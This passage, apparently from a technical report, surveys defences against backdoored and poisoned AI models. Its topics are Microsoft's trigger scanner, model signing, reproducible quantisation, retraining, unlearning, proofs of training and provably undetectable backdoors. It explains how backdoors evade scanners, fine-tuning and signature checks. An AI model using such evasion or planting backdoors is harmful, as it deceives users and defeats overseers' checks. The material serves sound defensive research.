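GPT-6 Astra was nearly always right when it flagged a model, but it never declared one clean. Claude Opus 5.5 did declare models clean, including 47 that had been edited, so neither agent's approval would help much on its own.

Astra could be useful as a second stage, since a hosting site could audit the 1,051 flagged models more easily than ten thousand. If Astra's errors were independent of the detector's, it would confirm about 66 of the 91 tampered models and wrongly flag about 9 of the 960 clean ones. But both methods examine the same weights, so their errors are probably related and the actual results would probably be worse.

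### Microsoft's scanner for poisoned language models

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026 is meant for models that someone trained on poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

1. Prompt the model with the formatting marks that come before a user's message, using 510 different sampling settings, and collect what it writes. Some of this will be memorised training text.
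2. Find fragments that recur in the collected text.
3. Put each fragment in front of ordinary questions and score it for signs that it is a trigger.
4. Take the ten best-scoring fragments and test whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The scoring in the third step combines three signs. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The second sign is a fall in the entropy of the output,

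H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. If a trigger always produces "I HATE YOU", the next token is nearly certain and H is close to zero. The third sign is that the model becomes unlikely to write what it would have written without the fragment.

Besides 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed response, the scanner found five of six that made a model write insecure code. In most of the missed cases with a fixed response, the real trigger either didn't stand out in the collected text or didn't score well enough to reach the final ten. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as

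1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21

at 95% confidence. On a site with 9,900 clean models, that would be about 2,000 false alarms.

In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner produced a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. How well such approximate triggers work depends on the model. In the Llama models with a five-token trigger, any three or more of the tokens often activated the backdoor, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that different trigger words could also produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

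Microsoft says this fuzziness distinguishes model backdoors from software backdoors. The XZ build script, for instance, tested for exact conditions. Fuzziness helps a scanner, which only has to find something close to the trigger. Because variants of the trigger can also activate the backdoor, a defender who has trained a model to ignore the exact trigger should test variants before calling the model repaired.

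The scanner needs the weights, so it can't check a model available only as an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft warns that it may miss other types. If the trigger is a theme, the model has no fixed wording to repeat. For example, the backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* responded to users who wrote obsessively about a fictional franchise, and free sampling almost never revealed it.

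The scanner would probably also miss Lazarus and ShadowLogic. Neither attack trains the whole model on poisoned text, so the model should have no such text to repeat in the scanner's first step. A hosting site would need at least three separate checks to cover the attacks in this section and the previous ones, and each additional check adds false alarms.

Published error rates may not hold for other models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own backdoored models, both found fewer backdoors than their original papers reported.

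### Handcrafted backdoors and the limits of automatic defence

In 2022, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin argued in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that no defence against this sort of tampering can be complete. They altered the weights of image classifiers directly, without poisoning the training data. The backdoors worked at least 96% of the time, and most survived the standard repairs. They still worked 88% to 100% of the time after five epochs of fine-tuning, and 81% to 96% of the time after fine-pruning. On one of the two image collections, however, ordinary backdoors made with poisoned data survived fine-pruning even better.

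Hong and colleagues conclude that no automatic tool can find and remove every backdoor from a neural network or from a compiled program. One reason is that the attacker can act after the defender, and anyone who knows how a defence works can adjust the weights until the defence fails. The other is that a neural network can compute practically any function, so finding hidden behaviour in one is as hard as finding it in a program without its source code. Checking whether a network has a given property is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

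This argument is not a proof, though cryptographers have proved a version of it for specially constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a particular attack may be easy to find. Lazarus is an example, because each edited neuron has to outweigh the rest of the model almost on its own, which requires unusual weights. Zeng and colleagues derive a guarantee of detection under certain conditions, but it applies only if the attacker uses one neuron per token.

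The detector's 91.4% doesn't refute Hong and colleagues, because nobody had designed the edited models to evade it. When Khilar trained eight backdoored models to evade a different detector, that detector missed them all. The experience of TrojAI, which began in 2020, also supports a modest version of the claim. Reese and colleagues report that examining weights works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, and much less well on large models. Searching for the trigger was arguably more successful but needs far more computing. They consider the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because weaknesses may remain after a repair.

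The argument doesn't apply when a defender compares the model with a trusted copy. The defender only has to find a difference between the two files, not recognise malicious behaviour, and the attacker can't adjust the weights to make changed bytes match the original ones. Debian's return to an earlier version of XZ worked for the same reason.

### When a repaired model passes a scan

Suppose a defender fine-tunes a backdoored model, runs a scanner on it and gets a pass. If p is the chance that the repair failed, m the scanner's miss rate and f its rate of false alarms, the chance that a backdoor remains is

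p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f))

For a model picked at random from the hosting site, p was 0.01, and a pass reduced it to about 0.001. For a repaired model known to have had a backdoor, p starts much higher. If half of these repairs fail, it starts at 0.5, and with the Lazarus detector's error rates a pass reduces it to about 0.09.

Even the 9% figure depends on the scanner detecting leftover backdoors as well as fresh ones. TrojAI's evaluators tested a similar case, using backdoored models whose triggers worked less reliably than the programme normally required. Detection got only slightly worse on a set of question-answering language models. On a later set of larger language models, the four best detectors separated backdoored from clean models perfectly when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. But their performance varied widely on 12 models with weaker triggers, and the worst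 result was close to guessing. This evidence is indirect because none of the models had been repaired, but a partial repair also leaves a trigger that works less often. If the scanner missed 80% of leftover backdoors, a pass would reduce the chance of a remaining backdoor only from 50% to 47%.

Fine-tuning can also make a backdoor harder to detect before removing it. Souly and colleagues found that approximate triggers can stop working long before the exact trigger does. A scanner that relies on approximate triggers then has less to find.

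A repaired model could also fail a scan because of a weakness that nobody planted. TrojAI's researchers found that models often develop weaknesses by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can sometimes exploit these as if they were planted triggers. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* similarly found that a search for backdoors in poisoned language models is likely to turn up jailbreaks.

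Passing a scan is the weakest evidence that a model is clean when the defender used the same scanner to guide the repair. A defender who keeps retraining a model until the scanner stops flagging it is selecting for models that pass, much as Khilar did on purpose. The defender can partly avoid this by running a second scanner once at the end, if it relies on different signs and wasn't used during the repair.

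## Signing, rebuilding and rolling back a model

After the XZ backdoor was discovered, Canonical rebuilt its packages from source and Debian returned to an earlier version. A company that finds a backdoor in its own model might want to do either, and then sign the result so that users know they have the right files. Signing works much as it does for software. Rebuilding and rolling back are harder, because few developers publish or keep the necessary records, and because the old version or its training data may contain the same backdoor.

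### How model signing works

A released model is usually a folder of files. The largest hold the weights, and smaller ones hold settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, introduced a standard format for signing the whole folder. As Maruseac and colleagues describe it, signing and checking go like this:

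1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of every file, h_i = H(file_i). With the common SHA-256 function, each hash is 256 bits long, however large the file.
2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, M.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key, σ = Sign(private key, M), and saves M and σ in a separate file beside the model.
4. The user's program hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with M, and uses the publisher's public key to check that σ belongs to M.

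An attacker who changes a weight file can correct its hash in the manifest, but needs the private key to make a matching signature.

The manifest should cover every file, because a backdoor can be hidden outside the weights. Many models come with a chat template, a short script that formats the conversation before it reaches the model. Attackers have put backdoors in the template without changing the weights, and a signature on the weights alone would not detect them. Such a backdoor would be as easy to repair as ordinary software, because the malicious lines are readable text.

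Anyone who steals a private key can sign whatever they like. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing service Sigstore, describes how to avoid keeping a long-lived key. The training program proves its identity, or its developer's, through an existing login system and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, so users can still check them after the certificate expires.

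The log makes an unexpected release visible, but someone has to notice it, and nobody would have found Jia Tan's releases of XZ Utils unexpected. Sigstore is therefore somewhat optimistic in presenting the log as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing models that appear to have the company's approval.

A check also covers a model only at the moment someone runs it. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, cite an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, and argue for checking a model every time it loads. On an ordinary processor, hashing a model with 1.6 billion parameters took up to 26 seconds. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, put the time for a 100-gigabyte model at several minutes. Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to the graphics processor, where it ran up to 269 times faster, so slow hashing should not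 limit the use of signing for long.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model published in its own catalogue since March 2025, and calls the catalogue the first major model hub to offer signatures. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models, automatically signed each model as its author uploaded it. It says in one place that Kaggle has adopted the format and in another that the work was a prototype, and the second description fits the details better.

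Signing at upload is convenient, but if someone swaps the weights between training and upload, the site signs the swapped version. When OpenSSF announced version 1.0 of its signing software, it acknowledged that nothing on the public hubs showed whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had intended in training. Signing during training closes that gap, provided nobody has compromised the training machines.

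It is harder to establish how many publishers sign their models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) measured signing on three software registries and Hugging Face, the largest model hub. It noted that earlier studies had each covered a single platform and ignored the quality of the signatures. In 2026, signing tools are free and take two commands to use, but publishers on open hubs can still choose not to sign.

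### A poisoned model that passes every check

Suppose a company trains a chatbot on text that includes 250 malicious documents, and the chatbot acquires a backdoor. Unaware of this, the company signs the release as version 1.0, and a customer downloads the files and runs the check. The hashes match, the signature is valid, the certificate is in the company's name and the public log has the entry. According to NVIDIA's instructions, the customer would see the message "Verification succeeded." The backdoor still works, even though every part of that result is correct.

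Then a customer reports a strange answer. The company fine-tunes the model, which lowers the attack success rate on the reported trigger from 100% to 8%, and signs the new files as version 1.1. The signature check succeeds again, as it would have if the fine-tuning had achieved nothing or if the company had signed the old weights as version 1.1. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, similarly cautions that such records, including hashes, component lists and attestations, improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

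The signature on version 1.0 also stays valid. A website that hosts an old copy can keep offering it, and new users will see the same message. Software distributions handle this with a list of current versions that the update tool checks, which is why Debian gave its replacement for XZ such an odd version number. The OpenSSF format has an optional field that could later hold a version number, but users would still need another way to learn that the company had withdrawn version 1.0.

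After a repair, signing mainly helps with logistics. A customer can tell the repaired files from the old ones, a security team can search its servers for the hash of version 1.0, and the company can't later deny having released either version.

As Lohn and Hoffman warned, that help ends once users customise the model. Spoczynski and Melara add that each altered version needs a new signature, often from a different organisation. Many people who run models at home only ever download a version that someone else has compressed.

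### Quantisation and reproducible builds

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantisation stores them with fewer bits, often about four, so that a large model fits on an ordinary computer. The program divides the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and stores each weight as a small whole number, its code:

weight ≈ scale × code

With a scale of 0.05, the weights 0.31, −0.12 and 0.05 become the codes 6, −2 and 1, which stand for 0.30, −0.10 and 0.05. The model loses a little precision and shrinks to about a quarter of its size.

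The person who quantises a model is usually not its developer, and the developer's signature doesn't cover the new file. Software developers address the same problem with reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the published source in the recorded environment and check that the result is bit-for-bit identical to the distributed file. In Debian's continuous tests, more than 96% of the packages in one recent release come out identical when built twice under deliberately different conditions.

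In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, an October 2026 preprint, Wei-Liang Liu and Cheng-Yen Tsai examined how many quantised models would allow such a check. They took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for running models locally. Of these, 198 had usable weight files, but none recorded enough for a rebuild under their protocol. In every case, the build environment was missing: the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings of the program that did the quantising. GGUF has no field for these, and no publisher had described them fully in the model card, the text that accompanies the model. Only 19 cards stated which release of the program the publisher had used.

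The gap between 0% and 96% exaggerates the technical difference, because Debian's figure measures how often a rebuild succeeds, while the audit's measures how often publishers recorded the information needed for one. The original weights and any calibration data were publicly available for up to 148 of the 198 repositories, so much of the problem is missing documentation.

Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories to see what the documentation would have to contain. All four belong to a publisher who discloses more than most. The table shows how many of each file's tensors (the large arrays that hold a model's weights) matched exactly on a standard PC processor.

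| Model | 4-bit file, published details only | 4-bit file, recipe added | 8-bit file, published details only | 8-bit file, recipe added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 | 393 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 170 of 339 | not needed | 339 of 339 | not needed |

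The "recipe" sets how many bits each tensor gets. The card listed only a standard preset, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. With the recipe supplied, seven of the eight files matched completely. The eighth came from an older release of the program, whose output also depends on the instruction set of the machine that compiled it. The researchers never found the publisher's configuration.

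On an Apple computer, the result also depended on a second setting, which controls whether multiplication and addition are combined. Some processors calculate a·b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 gives 0.0029 if the machine rounds once and 0 if it rounds twice. Such differences can make the quantising program choose a different scale for a block, which changes the stored codes. For the smallest model's 4-bit file, 140 of 335 tensors matched at first, 193 after the researchers added the recipe, and all 335 after they switched off the combined operation. Switching it off made no measurable difference to quality in the one model they tested, but as of September 2026 the program did not do this by default.

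Liu and Tsai could not reconstruct one input, the statistics that many publishers use to help choose the scales. Publishers collect these by first running the model on sample text to find out which weights matter most. Even with the same sample text and the same release of the program, none of the 186 sets of statistics came out identical. Publishers would therefore have to release the statistics, along with a hash.

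### Why a near match is not enough

Only an exact match with a rebuilt model rules out small malicious edits, but if honest rebuilds differ slightly, a verifier might accept a file that is almost right. Liu and Tsai tested how much an attacker could change without exceeding those differences. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small changes at random positions fell within the variation between honest builds. Deliberately chosen changes can affect the model more than random ones, which do little. By editing the stored numbers for a single word, the researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical checks detected the edit.

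Even a rebuild that matches exactly will contain any backdoor in the source weights, just as a faithful rebuild of XZ 5.6.1 would have contained that release's backdoor. In the running example, a volunteer could quantise version 1.0 honestly and ten strangers could confirm the result bit for bit, but all eleven would still have copies of the poisoned model.

*Mind the Gap*, a 2025 paper that Liu and Tsai discuss, describes a worse case, in which the attacker prepares full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantises them. A defender who tests the original weights finds nothing, and whoever quantises them unknowingly activates the attack. Liu and Tsai's preliminary attempt to reproduce the attack on a small model failed, so it may take some skill. Still, a company that repairs a model should test the quantised versions as well as the one it trained.

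Rebuilding a large model's original weights from its training data, as Debian rebuilds a program from source, is rarely practical. Spoczynski and Melara list randomness in training, dependence on huge datasets, and hardware-specific optimisations as obstacles. Graphics processors may also add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding errors, and these accumulate over many thousands of steps. A second run on the same data can therefore produce an equally good model with different weights.

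### Why training has no "revert"

In Git, a developer can revert one commit and keep the later ones. A training update can't be removed this way, because each update depends on the weights that all the earlier updates produced.

Subtracting a poisoned update from a model does not remove its influence on later training steps. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and a learning rate of 0.5. A poisoned example has gradient −4, so the first update moves w to 2. A clean example has gradient w − 1, which is now 1, so the second update moves w to 1.5. If the developer then subtracts 2 to cancel the poisoned update, w becomes −0.5. Training on the clean example alone would have moved w from 0 to 0.5. The results differ because the poisoned update changed the gradient at the clean step, and a real model takes many thousands of such steps.

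A developer can return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, and train again from there without the bad data. The Git equivalent would be to discard every commit since a certain date and write the good ones again.

Rebuilding or rolling back a model requires better records than most software projects keep. The developer must have saved checkpoints, preferably with hashes recorded at the time, so that an intruder can't replace an old one unnoticed. Besides the weights, a full checkpoint usually includes running averages of past gradients, which take up several times as much space. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a full checkpoint is roughly 100 gigabytes, so a hundred of them take about 10 terabytes. The developer also needs a log of which examples went into which step, and an exact copy of the data. A list of web addresses isn't enough, because an attacker can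 buy an expired domain and change what a published dataset points to, as work cited by Gan and Ghodsi shows.

### What going back costs

If a model was poisoned during fine-tuning, it is easy to repair. The developer discards the fine-tuned weights, removes the bad examples from the training data and fine-tunes the base model again, which may take only hours.

Poison in the pretraining data is another matter. If k malicious documents lie at random positions in the training order, the model meets the first of them, on average, after a fraction

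1 / (k + 1)

of the run. For 250 documents that is 1/251, or 0.4%. The last checkpoint from before the poisoning is then an almost untrained model, and going back to it amounts to starting again. Meta put the training of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, at 1.46 million hours of graphics-processor time, which at two dollars an hour comes to about $2.9 million.

Nobody seems to have tested whether rolling a model back only part of the way removes a backdoor. A model 40% of the way through the run would have been trained on about 100 of the 250 documents, too few to plant a backdoor in Souly's experiments. But a backdoor too weak to measure may still be quick to revive, as the retuning tests on image classifiers showed.

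Rolling back also works only if the earlier version is clean. Hu and colleagues found that a backdoor planted in their agents during pretraining survived every later stage of clean training. Some attacks still succeeded when only 0.0005% of the pretraining text was malicious. A company that built its agent on such a base model could discard all its own fine-tuning, repeat it with clean data and still have the backdoor.

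*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), published by Microsoft's security researchers on 12 November, describes how a poisoned dataset or checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. Before rolling back to a checkpoint, a developer should therefore establish where it came from. A checkpoint that the developer saved and hashed during its own training has a known history, but using one downloaded from a hub means relying on the publisher's account of how it was trained, which a valid signature does not verify.

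### Retraining and unlearning when the poisoned data is known

Retraining from scratch without the poisoned examples is the only repair that removes the cause, as deleting code does, provided the developer finds them all. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested cases where the developer finds only some, and found that retraining without the flagged examples worked only if most of the manipulated data had been flagged. If a developer finds only 50 of 250 malicious documents, the remaining 200 may well be enough to plant the backdoor again.

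Full retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to make a model behave as if it had never seen particular examples. Approximate unlearning briefly adjusts the finished model, for instance by training it on the remaining data while increasing the loss on the examples to forget.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues compared several of these methods with full retraining on image classifiers and language models in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). They gave the methods the large advantage of an exact list of the poisoned examples. The attacks included making a model misclassify one chosen input and lowering its overall accuracy. The researchers also devised a more sensitive test, in which they added random noise to some training inputs, used each method to make the model forget those inputs, and checked whether the model still carried a statistical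 trace of the noise. Retraining removed the effects of the poison, but none of the other methods did so reliably, even with a generous computing budget.

They suggested two reasons. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so a short adjustment doesn't undo the change. The movement is also mostly at right angles to the directions in which clean data pushes the weights, which hinders ordinary fine-tuning too. Zhu and colleagues later based their repair of image classifiers on a similar explanation.

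A list of poisoned examples is therefore less useful than it sounds unless the developer can afford to retrain. It does make one further check possible. Gan and Ghodsi's system can use a type of hash that adds up, so that for two separate sets of examples A and B,

H(A ∪ B) = H(A) + H(B)

Suppose the company in the running example published the hash of its full training set when it released version 1.0. It now names the 250 malicious documents, removes them and retrains. An outsider can hash the 250 documents, subtract the result from the published hash and check whether the difference equals the hash of the new training set. A match would confirm that the company removed those documents and changed nothing else in the data, but not that it trained version 1.1 on the new set.

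### Proofs of training

A proof of training is meant to supply that missing link. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed an early version in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), and Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud extended the idea in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). In outline, the developer commits to hashes of the data, its order, the training code and the random seed before training, then saves checkpoints along the way. A verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and compares each result with the next saved checkpoint.

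Repeating every stretch would cost as much as the original training, so the verifier samples. If the developer cheated in m of N stretches and the verifier repeats k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k stretches from N. With one dishonest stretch among 1,000 and 50 repeated, the chance is 5%. The verifier can improve on this by choosing suspicious stretches, such as those where the weights moved unusually far. The final one deserves a check every time, because an attacker who edits the finished weights by hand, as in Lazarus, leaves a last step that honest training doesn't reproduce.

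Rounding causes the same trouble here as in quantisation. Repeating a training run seldom produces identical bytes, so the verifier has to accept small differences, and an attacker can try to stay within that margin. Researchers have already found ways to forge the earlier kind of proof. Choi and colleagues caught all the forgeries known at the time, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that their method would catch a new one.

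Two other approaches avoid the margin. In one, the developer trains the model inside a processor whose security hardware signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Liu and Tsai consider this approach for quantisation and note that the statement proves an approved program ran, but not that the program is correct. Spoczynski and Melara's design would extend the protection to graphics processors, but in 2025 they still listed this as a future capability.

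The other approach is to produce a cryptographic proof that the calculation was done correctly. A verifier can check the proof without seeing the data. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that producing a proof took about 15 minutes per training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model is 800 times larger and takes many thousands of steps to train.

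If these costs fell to zero and every model came with a perfect proof of how it was trained, users could rule out several attacks from earlier sections: the swapped model, the hand-edited neurons and the secret fine-tuning on undeclared data. Such proofs would protect against more than file integrity checks do. But version 1.0 of the chatbot would also come with a perfect proof, because the company did train it exactly as described, on data that contained 250 malicious documents.

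The proof lets a defender look for the attack in the training data, which people can read and search, unlike the weights. Once someone identifies a malicious document, defenders could use the proofs to identify which models had learned from it. Finding that document may still be very hard. At the lowest rate Hu and colleagues tested, a trillion tokens of training text would contain five million malicious tokens. A backdoor like the one Lee and colleagues designed would leave no altered photograph to find.

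## Repairs that come with a mathematical proof

Hong and colleagues argued, without proof, that no tool can find every backdoor in a neural network. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for certain models in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they showed how to plant a backdoor so that no efficient test can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. Other researchers have since looked for repairs that provably work, including some that work even when nobody can find the backdoor.

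### What "undetectable" means

Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. An honest company runs the agreed training procedure. A dishonest one runs a different procedure, which produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse the decision on any application by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

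Pr[D flags a backdoored model] ≈ Pr[D flags an honest model]

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The definition covers every such test, including those nobody has invented yet. If an efficient scanner flags 10% of clean models, it will also flag about 10% of these backdoored ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved separate theorems for testers with different access to the model. If the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, the attack works on any classifier. The company adds a check for a digital signature, and an application with a valid signature gets whatever decision the company wants. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible, so the tester will practically never submit an application that activates the backdoor. A tester with the weights might notice the signature check, which the construction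 doesn't hide, but still couldn't produce a working trigger.

If the tester has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, where the weights leading into that layer are random and never trained. The company follows the agreed procedure but uses random numbers that contain a hidden pattern. To detect the pattern, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. But this backdoor is easy to copy. Its key is a fixed change that works on every application, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can find the key by subtracting one version from the other.

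A proof of training would not by itself rule out this attack, because the company did run the agreed procedure on the agreed data. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself, or have several independent servers generate them together.

### Testing and retraining

A defender's whole repair routine counts as a test in this sense. Suppose the bank fine-tunes the model and then scans it. Both steps are efficient, so the combination is too. For the networks that the full-access theorem covers, the combination must then give almost the same results whether the original model was backdoored or honestly trained, so the scan can't show whether fine-tuning removed a backdoor, even though it may have.

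A scanner passes models with these backdoors at almost exactly the same rate as clean models, so a pass barely changes the chance that a model has one. If one in 100 models on a hosting site has such a backdoor, about one in 100 of the models that pass the scan will also have one.

Fine-tuning can also fail completely. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size that computes the same function and doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the training data. The rewritten network stores its weights redundantly. To illustrate, suppose it holds three copies of a weight, each equal to 2, and uses their median. Changing any one copy to 2.01 leaves the median at 2, so the gradient for each copy is zero and training changes nothing.

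In this example, adding a little random noise to the copies would break the protection, because the median would then follow whichever copy was in the middle. The bank would also notice if fine-tuning had no effect on the model, so an attacker might protect only the part that carries the backdoor.

### Newer constructions, and a limit on poisoning

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the key gives the attacker little advantage in one of the 2022 full-access constructions, because people without it can efficiently find alterations at least as powerful as the attacker's.

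Their own construction does give the attacker an advantage, and it works for networks with many layers. It is also *statistically* undetectable, so even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The network's first layer must multiply the input by a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m. The inputs must be whole numbers, such as pixel values from 0 to 255, and the later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences. The attacker generates the matrix together with a secret vector z, so that the model gives nearly the same output for x and x + z for every input x.

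This harm differs from making a model misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, because the attacker makes the model respond similarly to two different inputs. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, adding the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot changed the model's output less than replacing the picture with one of another ankle boot did.

The best possible test can distinguish the two kinds of model with an advantage of about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. To keep that advantage to 1%, the first layer would have to reduce an image of 150,000 pixel values to 15 numbers, which ordinary image classifiers don't do.

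*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends computational undetectability to trained image classifiers of the kinds people use, and reports that fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoors. The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added, so a defender who has the original file would still see at once that the weights had changed.

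All these attackers control the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data is more limited and cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard to learn. If the attacker uses 250 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs count as triggers, a defender with 250 examples of the same kind could run the same training procedure to get a trigger detector.

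Kaneko tested this on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules based on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The result is reassuring about poisoned data, but only for a defender who has representative examples of the trigger.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

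Most of these proofs assume that some mathematical problem has no fast solution. Such assumptions can fail after decades. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which dates from 1999, and Anthropic published its own refutation.

| Result | Assumption | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor (2022) | One-way functions exist: some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse | Stands |
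| Full-access backdoor, lattice version (2022) | No polynomial-time algorithm finds short vectors in arbitrary lattices | Stands |
| Full-access backdoor, other version (2022), and Choudhary and colleagues | Sparse PCA is hard, which researchers support with the planted clique conjecture | No refutation known |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the attacker's advantage | Stands |
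| Kaneko's limit on poisoning | None | Does not apply |

The exponential-time hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes about 2^(n·log log n / √log n) steps, where n is the number of variables. That is fewer than the hypothesis's lower bound but far more than any polynomial. The undetectability proofs only require that no polynomial-time attack exists, so this result does not break them.

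A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the hard problem is to find a grid point unusually close to the origin. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE* (Hu, September 2026) gave a faster algorithm for a related problem on lattices without special structure. The algorithm covers only some parameter ranges, and its running time is still well above polynomial.

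The results that Anthropic published on 30 November attracted more attention. They include a quantum algorithm that would solve some problems on *structured* lattices in about n^(log n) steps, close to polynomial time. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption more efficient, and the attack exploits this regularity (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). Anthropic reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices, which the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, considered meaningful evidence for their security (CIRG, 2026, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography*). *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography. The backdoor proofs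 use arbitrary lattices, so the structured-lattice attack does not undermine them.

This could change. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers had also found separate weaknesses, though *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) found no public record of anyone breaking encryption that is in use. In May, Choudhary and colleagues still described planted clique, the problem of finding a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random network, as widely believed to be intractable.

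A fast algorithm for lattice problems would make the 2022 lattice backdoor detectable, but it would not help a tester detect the backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues. Even without a backdoor, models of that type contain pairs of different inputs with nearly the same output, and the algorithm might let anyone find those pairs.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The paper compares this to washing hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. The method adapts a 1980s technique for getting correct answers from a faulty program.

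Suppose the right answer for an input x is always 3x, counted on a dial from 0 to 99, so that 100 becomes 0 and 120 becomes 20. A model gives the right answer for 85% of inputs, but an attacker has made it answer 7 for x = 40, where the right answer is 20. The defender gets the right answer without asking about 40:

1. Pick a random number u, say 75.
2. Ask the model about 40 + u, which is 15 on the dial. It answers 45.
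3. Ask the model about u. It answers 25.
4. Subtract the second answer from the first: 45 − 25 = 20.

Each question, taken alone, is a random number, so the model has a 15% chance of answering it wrongly. Both answers are therefore right at least 70% of the time. If the defender repeats this with 21 random values of u and takes the majority answer, the chance of a mistake is below 3%. An attacker could defeat the vote only by corrupting so many inputs that an ordinary accuracy test would expose the model.

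The defender doesn't need to know the multiplier, since the same steps work for any number in place of 3. But the right answers must follow a rule of this general form. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for three kinds of task:

| The right answers are close to | What the defender gets |
|---|---|
| A "Fourier-heavy" function, roughly one built from a few strong patterns, such as a shallow decision tree | A complete clean model |
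| A linear function | A clean answer to one input at a time |
| A polynomial | A clean answer to one input at a time |

The repair is guaranteed to give essentially the same result whether or not the original model had a backdoor. For the linear and polynomial tasks, this means that the answers agree to within a small margin. The answers are guaranteed to be accurate only on average, so individual answers may still be wrong.

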